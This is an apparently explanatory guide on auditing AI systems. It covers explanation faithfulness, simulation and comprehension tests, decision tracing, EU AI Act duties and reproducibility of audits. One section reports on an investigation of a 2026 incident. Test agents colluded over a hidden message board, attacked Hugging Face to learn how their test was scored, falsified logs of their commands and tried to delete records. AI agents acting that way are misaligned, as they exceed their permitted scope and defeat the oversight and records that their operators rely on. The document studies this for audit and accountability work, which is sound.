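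The loan test is closer to the benefits office's situation. Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often than otherwise identical applicants. In one pair, it treated the same debt-to-income ratio as a decisive problem in one application and an acceptable risk in the other, and did not cite religion in either. An applicant who received the first explanation might spend months paying off debt without learning what had changed the decision. Religion changed few decisions, but a reader could not have told which ones from the explanations.

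Luo and colleagues propose a method for making a model's answer fit its explanation. It deletes every fact that the explanation did not credit, then asks the model again, so that the deleted facts can't affect the new answer. In the hint test, this raised the correlation between a fact's influence and how often the explanations credited it from 0.27 to 0.87 for one model and from 0.34 to 0.92 for the other. An auditor could similarly take a sample of flagged claims, delete everything the letters don't mention, and run the system again. If many flags disappear, information that affected them is missing from the letters. The test depends on careful editing, since a clumsy deletion can also remove other information.

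### The simulation test

Even a faithful explanation may be no use to its reader. In a simulation test, people try to predict what the system will do, and the auditor measures whether the explanation helps them:

1. Divide people at random into two groups, and show both the same claims with the system's decisions. Only one group also sees the explanations.
2. Show everyone altered versions of those claims without the decisions, and ask whether the system would flag them.
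3. Run the system on the altered claims to get the right answers.
4. Compare the two groups' shares of correct predictions.

Suppose each person makes one prediction, and 62% are correct without the explanation and 74% with it. The auditor needs to know whether a gap of 12 points could easily be chance. With *n* people in each group and an average success rate of 68%, the usual test is

*z* = (0.74 − 0.62) / √(0.68 × 0.32 × 2/*n*)

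A result is significant at the 5% level if *z* is at least 1.96. With 100 people per group, *z* is about 1.8, so the result is not significant. With 200 per group, the same percentages give a *z* of about 2.6, which is significant, and the 95% interval for the improvement runs from about 3 to 21 points.

A non-significant difference with 100 people per group does not show that the explanation doesn't help. If the true rates were 62% and 74%, a study of that size would miss the difference more than half the time. The auditor would need about 236 people per group for an 80% chance of a significant result. Asking each person for several predictions is cheaper than recruiting more people, but one person's answers are not independent, so the auditor should calculate a score for each person and compare those scores between groups.

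The test can also mislead if the claims are chosen at random. The benefits system flags 6% of claims, so someone who always predicted "no flag" would be right about 94% of the time, with or without an explanation. Using a sample in which the system flags about half the claims avoids this problem.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) expresses the benefit as a share of the possible improvement. In the example, people without the explanation could have improved by 38 points, and with it they gained 12, or 32% of the possible improvement. The researchers used AI models instead of people as predictors, and tested the explanations of 18 models on 7,000 pairs of similar cases, such as two patients who differed in one or two details. The explanations produced 11% to 37% of the possible improvement. A model's own explanations were also more useful than those written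 by other models that had given the same answer.

These results are more encouraging than those of the hint tests, but 5% to 15% of the explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men when swerving would have killed four women, and its explanation cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the genders, it swerved. An auditor could use AI predictors to find misleading explanations cheaply before recruiting people, who may have quite different difficulties with a text.

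### What studies with people have found

In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a simulation test with 200 people. An invented AI sorted wavy lines into two classes according to whether one short stretch contained a peak or a dip, and a coloured band was supposed to show which stretch mattered. The band was in exactly the right place for some participants, but for others only 85%, 70% or 55% of it covered the right stretch. Everyone practised on 20 lines with feedback, then made 20 predictions without it.

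People with the accurate band got 69% of predictions right, compared with 62.5%, 54% and 52.5% in the other groups and 50% expected from guessing. So people given an explanation that was 70% correct did little better than guessing. Even with accurate explanations, only 23 of 51 people got at least 16 of the 20 predictions right, and only 12 of those 23 could describe the pattern the AI used. Someone writing an appeal has to put the problem into words, so an auditor of the benefits office should also test whether people can describe the pattern.

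Every participant in this study saw some explanation, so it cannot show whether a bad explanation is worse than none. Other research suggests that explanations can make people trust an AI system without improving their decisions. *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2021 study by Gagan Bansal and others in which an AI helped participants judge reviews and answer questions from a law-school admission test. The AI was about as accurate as the participants. Explanations made people more likely to accept its wrong recommendations, and the people and the AI together did no better with explanations than without.

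Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested this with newer systems. They gave high-school graduates science and mathematics problems that were mostly too hard for them, along with an AI's answers, half of which were wrong. Each of the five groups had 25 people. Each person judged eight answers and received a small payment for every correct judgement.

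| What the group saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Correct judgements overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60% | 54% | 54% |
| Answer and an argument for it | 74% | 58% | 58% |
| Answer and the model's reasoning | 75% | 54% | 60% |
| Answer and a summary of the reasoning | 66% | 51% | 56% |
| Answer and arguments for and against it | 68% | 47% | 60% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning and one-sided arguments are persuasive but not informative, though their data support this only weakly. An argument for the answer raised acceptance of wrong answers by four points, about half the standard error for groups of this size, and overall accuracy also rose slightly. The researchers measured false trust as the share of accepted answers that were wrong, and this share was highest, at 47%, among people who saw no explanation.

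Showing people arguments for and against an answer gave the most promising result. It was the only format with which they accepted clearly more right answers and clearly fewer wrong ones than when they saw the answer alone. The benefits office could easily try this by showing caseworkers the strongest reason to doubt each flag next to the reason for it. The auditor would need much larger groups to confirm that this helps, and should measure separately how often caseworkers accept right and wrong flags.

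### Comprehension tests and satisfaction surveys

Asking people whether they understood an explanation is much easier than testing them, but the answers can be badly misleading. In the study by Baer and colleagues, 59% of people with the accurate band agreed that they understood how the AI worked. So did 40% and 37% of people in the two worst groups, who were predicting little better than chance. Across the groups, people's ratings of the explanation correlated at most 0.24 with the accuracy of their predictions. In the study by Palod and colleagues, participants rated one-sided arguments as helpful in 83% of cases and the model's reasoning as helpful in 57%, although people who saw the reasoning judged the answers at least as well.

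This may be partly because any fluent text is reassuring. Lukassen and colleagues gave AI judges written explanations of forecasts of a household's electricity use. The explanations did not make the judges more accurate on any of five tasks. In a control experiment, adding text raised the judges' confidence whatever the text contained. AI judges are weak evidence about people, but the control is worth copying. An auditor can separate the effect of the information from the effect of a longer letter by giving the comparison group a letter of the same length with no real explanation in it.

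A survey can still support findings about people's experience, but not a finding that they understood what they were told. It can show that claimants found a letter insulting or would rather phone than write, and open questions can reveal which sentence confused them.

To test understanding, the auditor could give people a letter about an invented claim, with a mistake in the letter such as a change of address that never happened. They would have to identify the fact that led the system to flag the claim, find the deadline and start a challenge that points out the mistake. They should be able to keep the letter in front of them, as a real claimant would. The auditor needs to write the marking scheme and set the pass mark beforehand. The auditor also needs to recruit people like those the system flags, including some who read Turkish more easily than the office's language, because policy staff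 would probably do well on a letter that many claimants couldn't use.

A good result shows that people like the participants can use the letter under test conditions. It doesn't show that the letter is true, because people can also understand a false reason. A simulation test depends on both truth and clarity, so if people do badly, the auditor won't know which is lacking. It therefore makes sense to check faithfulness first, to avoid spending money on testing the clarity of a false explanation.

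The office's records can show whether claimants manage to contest decisions in practice. In the earlier example, 450 of the system's 600 flags were wrong. If only 30 of those 450 claimants challenged the decision, the letter might be failing, but claimants might also have feared the office or had their payments restored before they could write. The auditor could phone a random sample of those who did not challenge the decision and ask what they thought the letter allowed them to do.

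## Tracing decisions to the people responsible

When a claimant challenges a stopped payment, someone at the office or its supplier should be able to explain who decided what. An auditor can test this by tracing a sample of decisions through the records to the people responsible. The sample will miss any system the auditor doesn't know about, so the auditor first checks whether the organisation can list the systems it runs.

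### Finding out which systems exist

New York City can't produce a complete list. Thomas DiNapoli, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies in the state, first examined the city's AI governance in 2023. His office published a follow-up on 27 August 2026, and Smart Cities Dive reports that the city had only partially implemented each of the three original recommendations. It had not finished setting requirements for approving AI tools or for monitoring their accuracy and bias.

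Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026) reports that the Comptroller repeatedly raised concerns that the city relies on agencies to report their own tools and carries out some risk assessments only on a voluntary or consultative basis. The city also had no formal process for the public to raise concerns about AI. A spokesperson for the city's technology office replied that its annual report in March had documented a record number of algorithmic tools. That number could have risen because agencies used more tools or because they reported more of them, and it does not measure how many tools went unreported.

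An agency can fail to report an AI tool without meaning to hide it. The 2023 audit found that the city's buildings department let inspectors use AI to spot defects in facades but did not require them to report it, as The Forum described at the time. The department may therefore not have known how many inspections involved AI. City agencies also still disagree about what counts as AI, so two could use the same software and only one report it.

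To check such a list, an auditor can compile a second one from records created for other purposes, such as invoices, software inventories and logs of network connections to AI services. Suppose agencies report 40 systems, and a search of purchasing records finds 30, of which 18 are among the 40. The two lists then contain 52 different systems. The agencies reported 60% of the systems found in purchasing records (18 of 30). If the lists are independent, the agencies also reported about 60% of all systems, which implies a total of about 67 (40/0.6), with about 15 on neither list. The true total is probably higher, because expensive systems tend to appear on both lists and free chatbots on neither.

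The GUARD Act, which the city council passed in November 2025, should help. It creates an Office of Algorithmic Accountability and requires a public inventory of AI tools, according to BABL AI's *New York City Provides Update on AI Action Plan*. The office was due by June 2026. When Route Fifty covered the audit, the city had budgeted for six positions but had announced nothing further about the office's work. In *State audit warns of major gaps in oversight as AI spreads* (2025), the Comptroller found similar problems at state agencies, which had no inventory of the AI they used and largely had to interpret their own responsibilities.

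### Following a decision backwards

The auditor draws a random sample of decisions that affected people. In the benefits office, these could be stopped payments, taken from the payment records. For each one, the auditor asks for the following:

| Step | Record | What a missing record may show |
|---|---|---|
| Output | Log entry with the score, the flag and the time | The office can't prove that the system prompted the decision |
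| Model version | Version number, and the supplier's notes on what changed | Nobody knows which test results apply |
| Input data | The facts the system received, and where they came from | A claimant can't show that the data were wrong |
| Settings | The threshold that day, and a history of who changed it | Someone can change who gets flagged without leaving a name |
| Human reviewer | Name, decision, reasons and time spent | The review may not have taken place |
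| Approving manager | Signed approval of this version, use and threshold | Nobody accepted responsibility for the risk |
| Complaint route | The letter, any complaint and its outcome | The claimant could not reach anyone able to reverse the decision |

Suppose the system flagged a claim on 14 March with a score of 27. The log shows version 3.2 and a threshold of 25. According to the settings history, an engineer at the supplier lowered the threshold from 30 on 2 March. But the manager's approval dates from January and covers version 3.1 with a threshold of 30.

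All the records exist, but nobody at the office approved the rule that stopped this payment. The manager can truthfully say that the approved threshold was 30, and the engineer may be able to cite a contract that lets the supplier adjust it. The auditor can report that the office doesn't control changes to its own system. The next step would be to count the other payments stopped after 2 March on scores between 25 and 30, because those claimants may be entitled to a new decision.

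The auditor can check the records by running the logged facts through version 3.2 again. If the score isn't 27, some record is wrong or incomplete. This check is harder with a language model because its answers vary, so the log must also include the full prompt and the settings that control randomness.

Tracing a decision can take hours, so the sample will usually be smaller than the 300 letters in the earlier test. If the office could not trace 5% of its decisions, a random sample of 59 would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. Each file's creation date is worth checking, since an approval signed the week after the auditor asked for it is poor evidence of what the manager knew in January. A missing record isn't always suspicious, because data-protection rules may have required the office to delete it. In that case, there should be a written deletion schedule.

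### Testing whether reviewers overrule the system

A reviewer's name in a log shows that someone opened the file. An auditor can start to find out whether the review made any difference by checking how often reviewers overruled the system. In the earlier example, the system flagged 600 claims, and investigators later found that 450 of the flags were wrong. Suppose caseworkers had reviewed all 600 before the office stopped any payments, and had overruled 12. Even if all 12 were among the wrong flags, the caseworkers would have caught fewer than 3% of the mistakes.

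The 12 overruled flags would mean little without the investigators' figure, because reviewers who overrule 2% of flags are doing well if 2% of flags are wrong. Where nobody has investigated the flags, the auditor can put test cases into the reviewers' ordinary work. For example, the auditor could invent 80 flagged claims, 40 with files that plainly contradict the flag and 40 with files that support it. If reviewers overrule 6 of the unjustified flags and 4 of the justified ones, the difference could easily be chance, so there is no good evidence that they can tell the two apart. If they overrule 30 of the unjustified flags and 4 of the justified ones, they are catching most obvious errors, though perhaps not subtle ones.

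Managers have to agree to a test that uses invented claims, and the office must make sure the claims don't trigger real payments or letters. Results are best reported for the whole group of caseworkers, because one who accepts every flag may be following instructions, or may have two minutes to read a file that needs twenty. The auditor can look for these causes in the log of how long each file stayed open and in the steps the software requires. If accepting a flag takes one click but overruling it takes a written justification and a supervisor's signature, the software's design may explain the result better than the caseworkers' judgement does.

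### Testing complaints, whistleblower channels and oversight bodies

Auditors trace a decision backwards, but complaints are easier to follow forwards from when they are filed. The auditor can take 30 complaints and check whether each one reached someone able to restore the payment, and whether anyone linked it to the system's log. Making a few test complaints, including one by phone in Turkish, can reveal obstacles that never appear in the files because people gave up. The number of complaints on record is weak evidence if staff record them inconsistently. *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt, reports that the Comptroller found this fault in a separate audit of the city's hiring-tool law.

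An empty whistleblower channel may mean that nothing has gone wrong, or that employees don't know about the channel or fear what will happen if they use it. With the board's consent, an employee could submit a realistic test report about a manager, and the auditor could record how long the reply took and who saw the report. If the manager saw it, the channel failed. The auditor could also choose a problem that has already come to light and ask the people who knew about it whether they tried to report it. Former employees may speak more freely unless they signed agreements that prevent it, so the auditor should ask to see the standard wording of those agreements.

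Auditors can learn more about a board committee or ethics panel by tracing the last few serious problems than by checking the minutes to confirm that it met. For each problem, they can establish when the committee heard about it, from whom, what it decided and whether anyone carried out the decision. A committee that has approved every system may have seen only good proposals, but an auditor would expect it to have imposed conditions or delays on at least some. It also matters whether the committee ever hears from anyone except the managers it oversees. An outside auditor hired under the White House Accord could ask to meet the board committee without the company's executives present.

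### What EU law requires organisations to record

Under Article 12 of the EU AI Act, high-risk systems must be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can identify risks and substantial modifications and monitor the system in use. The law lists minimum contents only for the logs of systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical traits. Those logs must identify the people who verified the results (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 12*). The benefits office's log could probably comply without naming any caseworker, so an auditor who wants the name needs a criterion beyond Article 12.

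Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs for at least six months, according to Bernstein's *EU AI Act Article 12 evidence pack*, a guide to assembling these records. That may be too short for accountability. If an appeal takes eight months to reach a tribunal, the office could lawfully have deleted the log of the disputed decision by then, unless another law requires the office to keep it. An auditor can compare the retention period with how long appeals take.

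For systems like the benefits office's, both articles apply from 2 December 2027, along with the Act's other high-risk duties. Systems already on the market by then are covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Under a special rule in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus, providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply. An office that keeps its present system largely unchanged could therefore have no logging duty under the Act for more than three and a half years.

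Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents to the authorities. The normal deadline is 15 days after the provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident. It falls to 10 days if someone has died, and to two days for a widespread infringement or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. A breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights can also be a serious incident, so wrongly stopping payments to people of one nationality might count. The auditor can test the process by comparing the date of the first internal email about a problem with the date of the report.

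The European Commission's text of *Article 73* also protects evidence. After reporting, the provider must investigate, but it must inform the authorities before altering the system in any way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. A supplier that restored the threshold to 30 before telling anyone could make the trace above much harder.

It is unclear when providers must start reporting incidents under Article 73. The article took effect on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*, and is not among the postponed provisions listed in Holistic AI's *Article 113*. But, like the right to an explanation under Article 86, it depends on the postponed rules that classify systems as high-risk. If the duty already applies, some providers have to report incidents before they have to keep the logs that would explain them. According to act legal's *Serious incident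 reporting under the EU AI Act*, providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, must separately document serious incidents and report them to the AI Office.

### How responsibility gets lost between companies

Suppose the benefits office's chatbot gives a claimant the wrong deadline for an appeal, so the claimant appeals too late. One company developed the language model, and a second built the chatbot by connecting the model to a database of benefit rules. The office changed the deadline in April but sent the new rules to an employee who had left the second company. The model correctly summarised the text it received, the database worked as designed, and the office had announced the change. Each organisation could pass an audit of its own part despite the error.

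Audits of how the parts of a system work together are rare and immature. Davis, Martin and Moon (2026), in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, screened 4,259 documents on AI auditing and found 58 that focused on this integration. Nearly two-thirds of the 58 proposed an approach instead of applying an existing one. About a third concerned healthcare and only 5% concerned public services. They also cite a review in which 57.3% of measures for responsible AI targeted the model and 3% targeted the full system. Their search ended in November 2024, so the count leaves out two years in which companies have connected models to far more tools.

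Davis and colleagues contrast this with aviation, where integration audits are mandatory and have existed since the 1960s. Independent auditors follow a traceable process under a recognised standard and test at the level where the fault could occur, so they check requirements on the whole aircraft by testing all of it. These audits can still fail. The researchers attribute the two Boeing 737 MAX 8 crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people, partly to control software that was updated without adequate review and to pilots' lack of training in countering its errors.

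Their example from AI is Belo, a financial technology company in Argentina that suddenly lost access to Anthropic's Claude, which disrupted service for more than 60 accounts. The company's only recourse was a Google Form. Customers could complain to Belo, but it had no named person to contact about its own complaint. An auditor checking the complaint route should therefore follow it past the deployer to its suppliers.

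The Digital Omnibus is meant to prevent information from getting lost in this way. The provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its components must agree in writing on what information and technical access the provider will get. If another company modifies a system so much that it becomes the new provider, the original provider must hand over documentation and disclose known limits and failures. Like the logging rules, these two duties apply from 2 December 2027 at the earliest, and authorities cannot fine companies for breaching them before then. However, the original provider is exempt from the second duty if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. A sentence in the terms of use might therefore leave the new provider fully responsible for a system with only part of the information about it. Davis and colleagues also note that it is unclear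 how much a company can modify a system before it takes on these obligations.

For each record in the backward trace, the auditor can write down which company holds it and which contract clause entitles the others to see it. The auditor can then test this arrangement with a drill, reporting an invented fault, such as a wrong appeal deadline, to the office's help desk. The auditor records whether the report reaches the chatbot's builder and the model's developer, how long this takes, and who agrees to fix the fault.

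### Reconstructing the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was running a cybersecurity test on tens of thousands of AI agents. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them communicated through an improvised message board, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) attempts to reconstruct these events from the records. Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, worked at OpenAI's offices for six days over three visits. METR and OpenAI had agreed on seven questions, covering the models, their instructions, the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning, concealment, collaboration, and whether the test itself contributed.

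For the first two visits, the investigators had about 285 transcripts of what individual agents did and thought. OpenAI had selected these by searching for signs of the intrusion, so the sample could easily overstate how many agents took part. After the investigators pointed out the gaps, OpenAI provided 1,196 transcripts, some of which they already had, chosen because the agents had interacted with the message board.

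To test whether this set was complete, the investigators then picked 100 messages at random from the board and tried to find the action that had produced each one. From this they concluded that the agents in their set accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board, but many transcripts had gaps, so the records covered only a little over 90% of it. The transcripts also lacked times for individual actions, so the investigators estimated these and checked their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved.

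In about 7% of the transcripts, an agent had made the record show a different command from the one it ran. All the cases the investigators found were small experiments. Their search missed some cases, so the real share is probably higher. Any audit of AI agents that relies on logs the agents can influence has this problem. Investigators could compare those logs with a second log kept on a computer the agents can't reach.

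Three people could not read more than a thousand very long transcripts, so they delegated much of the analysis to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 worth of free credits. Copies of the same model made up about 5% of the agents in the attack. As an analyst, it overlooked data, invented differences between datasets and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. METR did not catch it lying but could not rule out that it had lied. A model from another developer might have been safer, if OpenAI had been willing to share the transcripts with one.

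Even so, the investigators could answer much of what they had agreed to ask:

| Question | Finding |
|---|---|
| Which models took part? | About 95% of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Why did they attack? | Mainly to learn how the test was scored, although they recognised that this was outside their task |
| Did they conceal their actions? | Some tried to falsify or delete records, and METR found no successful deletion but could not exclude it |
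| Did the test contribute? | Yes, because an estimated 30–40% of its targets could not be broken into in the permitted way, which drove agents to look for ways to cheat |

They were less able to establish causes. They could not repeat the situation with one instruction changed because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the research model. An OpenAI researcher said the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain why they obeyed one another, but investigating the training was out of scope.

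OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the scope and terms of the engagement. It limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty, down from over a hundred in the private version, and removed some details of how it had trained and used the research model. METR says OpenAI redacted nothing else that was important to METR's conclusions, except where the report notes it. The investigators also say that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future influenced some of their drafting and editing decisions.

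METR could trace messages to individual agents, but the trace stops too early to establish who was accountable. On 4 July, before the attack, the agents' activity caused an outage in an internal OpenAI service that they were also using to communicate. OpenAI began a security investigation the next day. On 6 July it switched to a fresh copy of the service, which erased the agents' earlier messages, and on 7 July it approved a restart of the experiments. The new message board appeared a day later. The decision to restart is attributed only to OpenAI. An auditor would want to know who approved it, what that person knew about the earlier messages, and whether anyone objected, but the seven questions did not cover OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation or its plans to fix the problem.

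No law forced a fuller inquiry. Goyal and colleagues call this the only external investigation and note that the incident did not trigger mandatory reporting under California's SB 53, which defines a critical safety incident narrowly. A commenter on the version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* posted to the forum LessWrong called for "NTSB-level access and editorial independence", referring to the US agency that investigates transport accidents. METR was more positive, praising OpenAI for inviting outsiders in early and supplying more data when asked. OpenAI's cooperation clearly improved the evidence, but the company could still decide which questions were open to investigation.

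The EU's AI Office has stronger powers over systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model. Under the Digital Omnibus, its officials can enter business premises in the EU, copy records and question staff. The office can also appoint independent auditors to help and order a company to preserve data. These powers might not have covered this incident, because the AI Act largely exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. An investigator with these powers could have started by asking to speak to the person who gave the approval of 7 July.

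## Getting the same result from different teams

If an organisation disputes an audit, the most convincing reply is that a different team has reached the same finding. But two competent teams can disagree for reasons unrelated to the system, so the first auditor should plan from the start for another team to repeat the audit.

### Repeating, redoing and transferring an audit

What counts as the same result depends on what the other team does:

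| Check | What the other team does with the chatbot test | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat | Runs the first team's code on its 400 saved replies | Whether the first team calculated its result correctly |
| Redo | Collects new questions, tests the same version and marks the replies itself | Whether the finding depends on who did the test |
| Transfer | Applies the same criteria and method to another developer's chatbot | Whether the method can compare systems fairly |

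Researchers use "reproducible" and "replicable" inconsistently, so it is safer for a report to describe the check than to rely on either word.

A repeat should find exactly 368 disclosures again, but a redo almost certainly won't. Suppose a new team asks 400 new questions and counts 374 disclosures, or 93.5%, against the first team's 92%. The standard error of the difference is

√(0.92 × 0.08/400 + 0.935 × 0.065/400) ≈ 0.018

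or 1.8 percentage points, so a gap of 1.5 points could easily be chance. Yet under the rule for testing the developer's claim of 95%, the first team would report that the claim is not supported and the new team that its test cannot settle the matter. Teams should therefore compare their rates before they compare their verdicts. If they had agreed beforehand to pool their data, they would have 742 disclosures in 800 conversations and an interval of about 91.0% to 94.5%, which is below the claim.

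### An attempt to redo audits of TikTok

In *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues (2025) tried to repeat published audits of how the app chooses videos, more than three and a half years after the main audit. Like the original auditors, they ran pairs of automated accounts that differed in one respect, such as location or whether the account liked certain videos. Each account watched 250 videos in each of four sessions. The work took about nine person-months over five months, partly because the website had changed so much that they had to rewrite the software.

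The earlier audit had found that following a creator influenced TikTok's recommendations most, whereas Mosnar and colleagues found that watching a video did. But data they later requested from TikTok suggested that its recommender may have ignored likes and follows in some of their tests. The follow button also did not seem to work on the website, even for ordinary accounts. The new result is therefore weak evidence that TikTok changed its algorithm. Using a different metric on the same data could also produce completely different findings.

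When they repeated some of the tests soon afterwards with new accounts, they found no significant differences. The method gave consistent results over a short period, but this doesn't explain why the results differed from the older audit's. The platform, its videos and details of the method had all changed since that audit.

### Joint tests by government institutes

Government AI institutes have run joint tests partly to find out what makes results vary. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025) describes a test of how well models follow safety rules in different languages. The South Korean and Singaporean institutes tested whether agents leak data (Singapore AI Safety Institute, *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks*, 2026). The most informative joint test for auditors is one of AI agents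 by institutes and government offices from eight countries and the European Commission (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, *International Joint Testing Exercise*, 2026).

In one half of the exercise, the UK, Australia and the EU's AI Office tested two models on two sets of hacking puzzles, Cybench and Intercode. They first agreed on common settings, including ten attempts per puzzle and a limit on how much text a model could process. Each team then varied different settings. The choice of puzzle set affected the results most. Neither rewording the agent's instructions nor removing one of its tools made a significant difference. A higher temperature, the setting that controls randomness, made one model less successful but not the other.

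The exercise also shows how to check whether a test remains fair when used on another model. One model reached the text limit in about 81% of its failed attempts at Cybench, while the other usually gave up earlier. Doubling the limit hardly improved the success rate, which suggests that the limit was not unfair to the first model.

In the other half, national teams judged by hand how agents handled 156 tasks involving fraud or private information, in nine languages. Annotators sometimes judged the same record differently. They also disagreed about the rules, such as whether an agent may send a patient's data to a doctor without anonymising it. Some forced a pass or fail on unclear cases, while others were more likely to mark them "not applicable". Seah and colleagues recommend that teams agree early about what counts as a pass in ambiguous tasks.

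The institutes shared software and agreed on methods in advance, so the exercise can't show how often fully independent teams would agree. It is better evidence about which details teams need to settle first.

### Ambiguous criteria and Cohen's kappa

Suppose one of the benefits office's letters says a case was flagged because of "a change in your circumstances". One assessor accepts that this states which facts prompted the flag, and another doesn't. The remedy is to add worked examples to the criterion, especially borderline ones, and have both assessors practise on letters outside the sample. They then score the sample separately and keep their original marks.

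Training may not be enough to make different teams reach the same result. *Scalable Conversational Assessment* (2026), a paper on exams, cites research in which training did not eliminate the differences between graders. It also cites a study by Messer and others in which 28 graders in computing education used the same marking guide but showed almost no agreement. They were inconsistent even when they regraded work they had already marked. Auditors therefore need to measure agreement instead of assuming that a good guide produces it.

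The percentage of items on which two scorers agree can be misleading, because they would agree on some items by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

*κ* = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 if the scorers always agree and 0 if they agree no more often than chance would predict.

In the 2025 transparency index, the scorers of Wan and colleagues agreed on 89.4% of items. Chance agreement depends on how many points each scorer awarded. The final average was 41%, after an average rise of up to ten points when companies saw their drafts, so a reasonable assumption is that both scorers originally awarded between 31% and 41%. At 31%, two scorers working at random would both award the point on 0.31² = 9.6% of items and both withhold it on 0.69² = 47.6%, so they would agree on about 57%. At 41%, they would agree on about 52%. Kappa is then between

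(0.894 − 0.572) / (1 − 0.572) ≈ 0.75

and

(0.894 − 0.516) / (1 − 0.516) ≈ 0.78

The scorers avoided at least three-quarters of the disagreements expected by chance. This is a good result, but they were on the same team and could discuss the criteria with the people who wrote them. A new team might agree with these scorers less often.

When nearly everything passes, two assessors can have high overall agreement but disagree about most of the failures. Suppose they check 300 letters, each fails 15, and they agree on 276, or 92%. Chance agreement is 90.5%, so kappa is only about 0.16. They agreed on only three failures, and each failed 12 letters that the other passed. The audit's finding depends on those failures, so the assessors need to clarify the criterion and score again.

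### Random outputs

Because a language model's answers vary, each team should run the test several times and report an interval.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 tasks that are easy for people, such as counting the mugs in a picture without steam rising from them. The tasks came in groups of four close variants, and each model tried every task six times. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of tasks correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to get all four variants right on four tries each.

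For each variant, the stricter measure is the chance that four tries picked at random from the six are all correct. A model that gets five of six tries right scores 83% on the ordinary measure but 33% on the stricter one, because only 5 of the 15 possible sets of four tries leave out the failure. The researchers then multiply the scores for the four variants together.

The choice of measure can greatly change a comparison. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on a single try but 29.4 behind on the stricter measure. Two teams that don't state which measure they used could both do sound work and still disagree about how far apart the models are.

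On average, about half of the shortfall on the stricter measure came from tasks that a model got wrong every time, so any team would find those failures. The other half came from tasks with mixed results, on which two teams that each tried once could easily disagree. Kelly and colleagues had selected tasks that at least one earlier model failed, so the scores don't measure how often models make mistakes in everyday use.

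Mixed results were even more common in the hacking tests by Seah and colleagues. One model solved 49% of the Intercode puzzles on some attempts but not others, and the other model did so for 57%. The uncertainty in the success rates fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off, so after five, an auditor would probably learn more from new puzzles than from repeating old ones.

### Changed models

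To repeat a test on the same system, a team needs to know the exact version tested and the dates of the first test. Even then, requests for that version may go to a different model. Gemini 3.5 Flash, for example, had been retired before Kelly and colleagues ran their final tests, and requests for it went to Gemini 3.6 Flash. Someone repeating an older test of Gemini 3.5 Flash could have tested its successor by mistake.

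An auditor can ask the developer to keep the tested version available for a fixed period, such as until the deadline for disputing the audit. If the developer refuses, the new team can at least repeat the analysis using the saved replies. The new team can also start by asking the current system a small set of the original questions. A large difference in the results would suggest that something has changed, though a small set would miss a small change. Outsiders can't see a version number on a platform such as TikTok, so the date may be the only way to identify what they tested.

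Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to lapse automatically when a key assumption stops being true. The audit report on the benefits office's chatbot could state that its findings expire when the developer updates the model or the office changes its system prompt.

### Prompts, settings and arithmetic

A team should publish its code, full prompts and every setting so that others can repeat its test. One setting that matters is reasoning effort, which controls how much a model reasons before answering. When Kelly and colleagues reduced it from high to low, Gemini 4 Carbon's score on the stricter measure fell from 80.5% to 63.1%. Its score fell from 97.5% to 55.1% on mathematical and algorithmic tasks, but by only three points on visual tasks. Gemini 4 Neon's overall score hardly changed, so a team can't assume that a setting is unimportant for one model because it made little difference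 to another.

The way a computer rounds numbers can also affect an audit. Zhang and Chu (2026), in *Same Model, Different People*, kept the model, records, threshold and audit code fixed and varied only the numerical settings and hardware. With strict settings, none of a small language model's 204,204 decisions changed on any of three chips. With coarser rounding, 41 decisions changed on one Nvidia chip and 39 on another, and only about 38% of the people affected on either chip were affected on both. These changes did not reverse any fairness verdict under the tests the researchers had specified in advance.

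A more compressed number format, FP8, had a larger effect on a second model that classified people's employment status. The model selected 54% of people instead of 45%, and the gap between the selection rates for men and women fell from 0.0567 to 0.0417. This was below the limit of 0.05, so the model passed a test that it had failed with strict settings. The model failed again when Zhang and Chu made it select the same number of people as before, so they don't conclude that FP8 is fairer.

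Whenever changing the numerical settings changed a pass-or-fail verdict, the result's uncertainty interval included the limit. This is reassuring for auditors whose results are far from a limit. Auditors whose results are close to one would do well to record the number format and hardware, and to report that the test was inconclusive.

### AI graders

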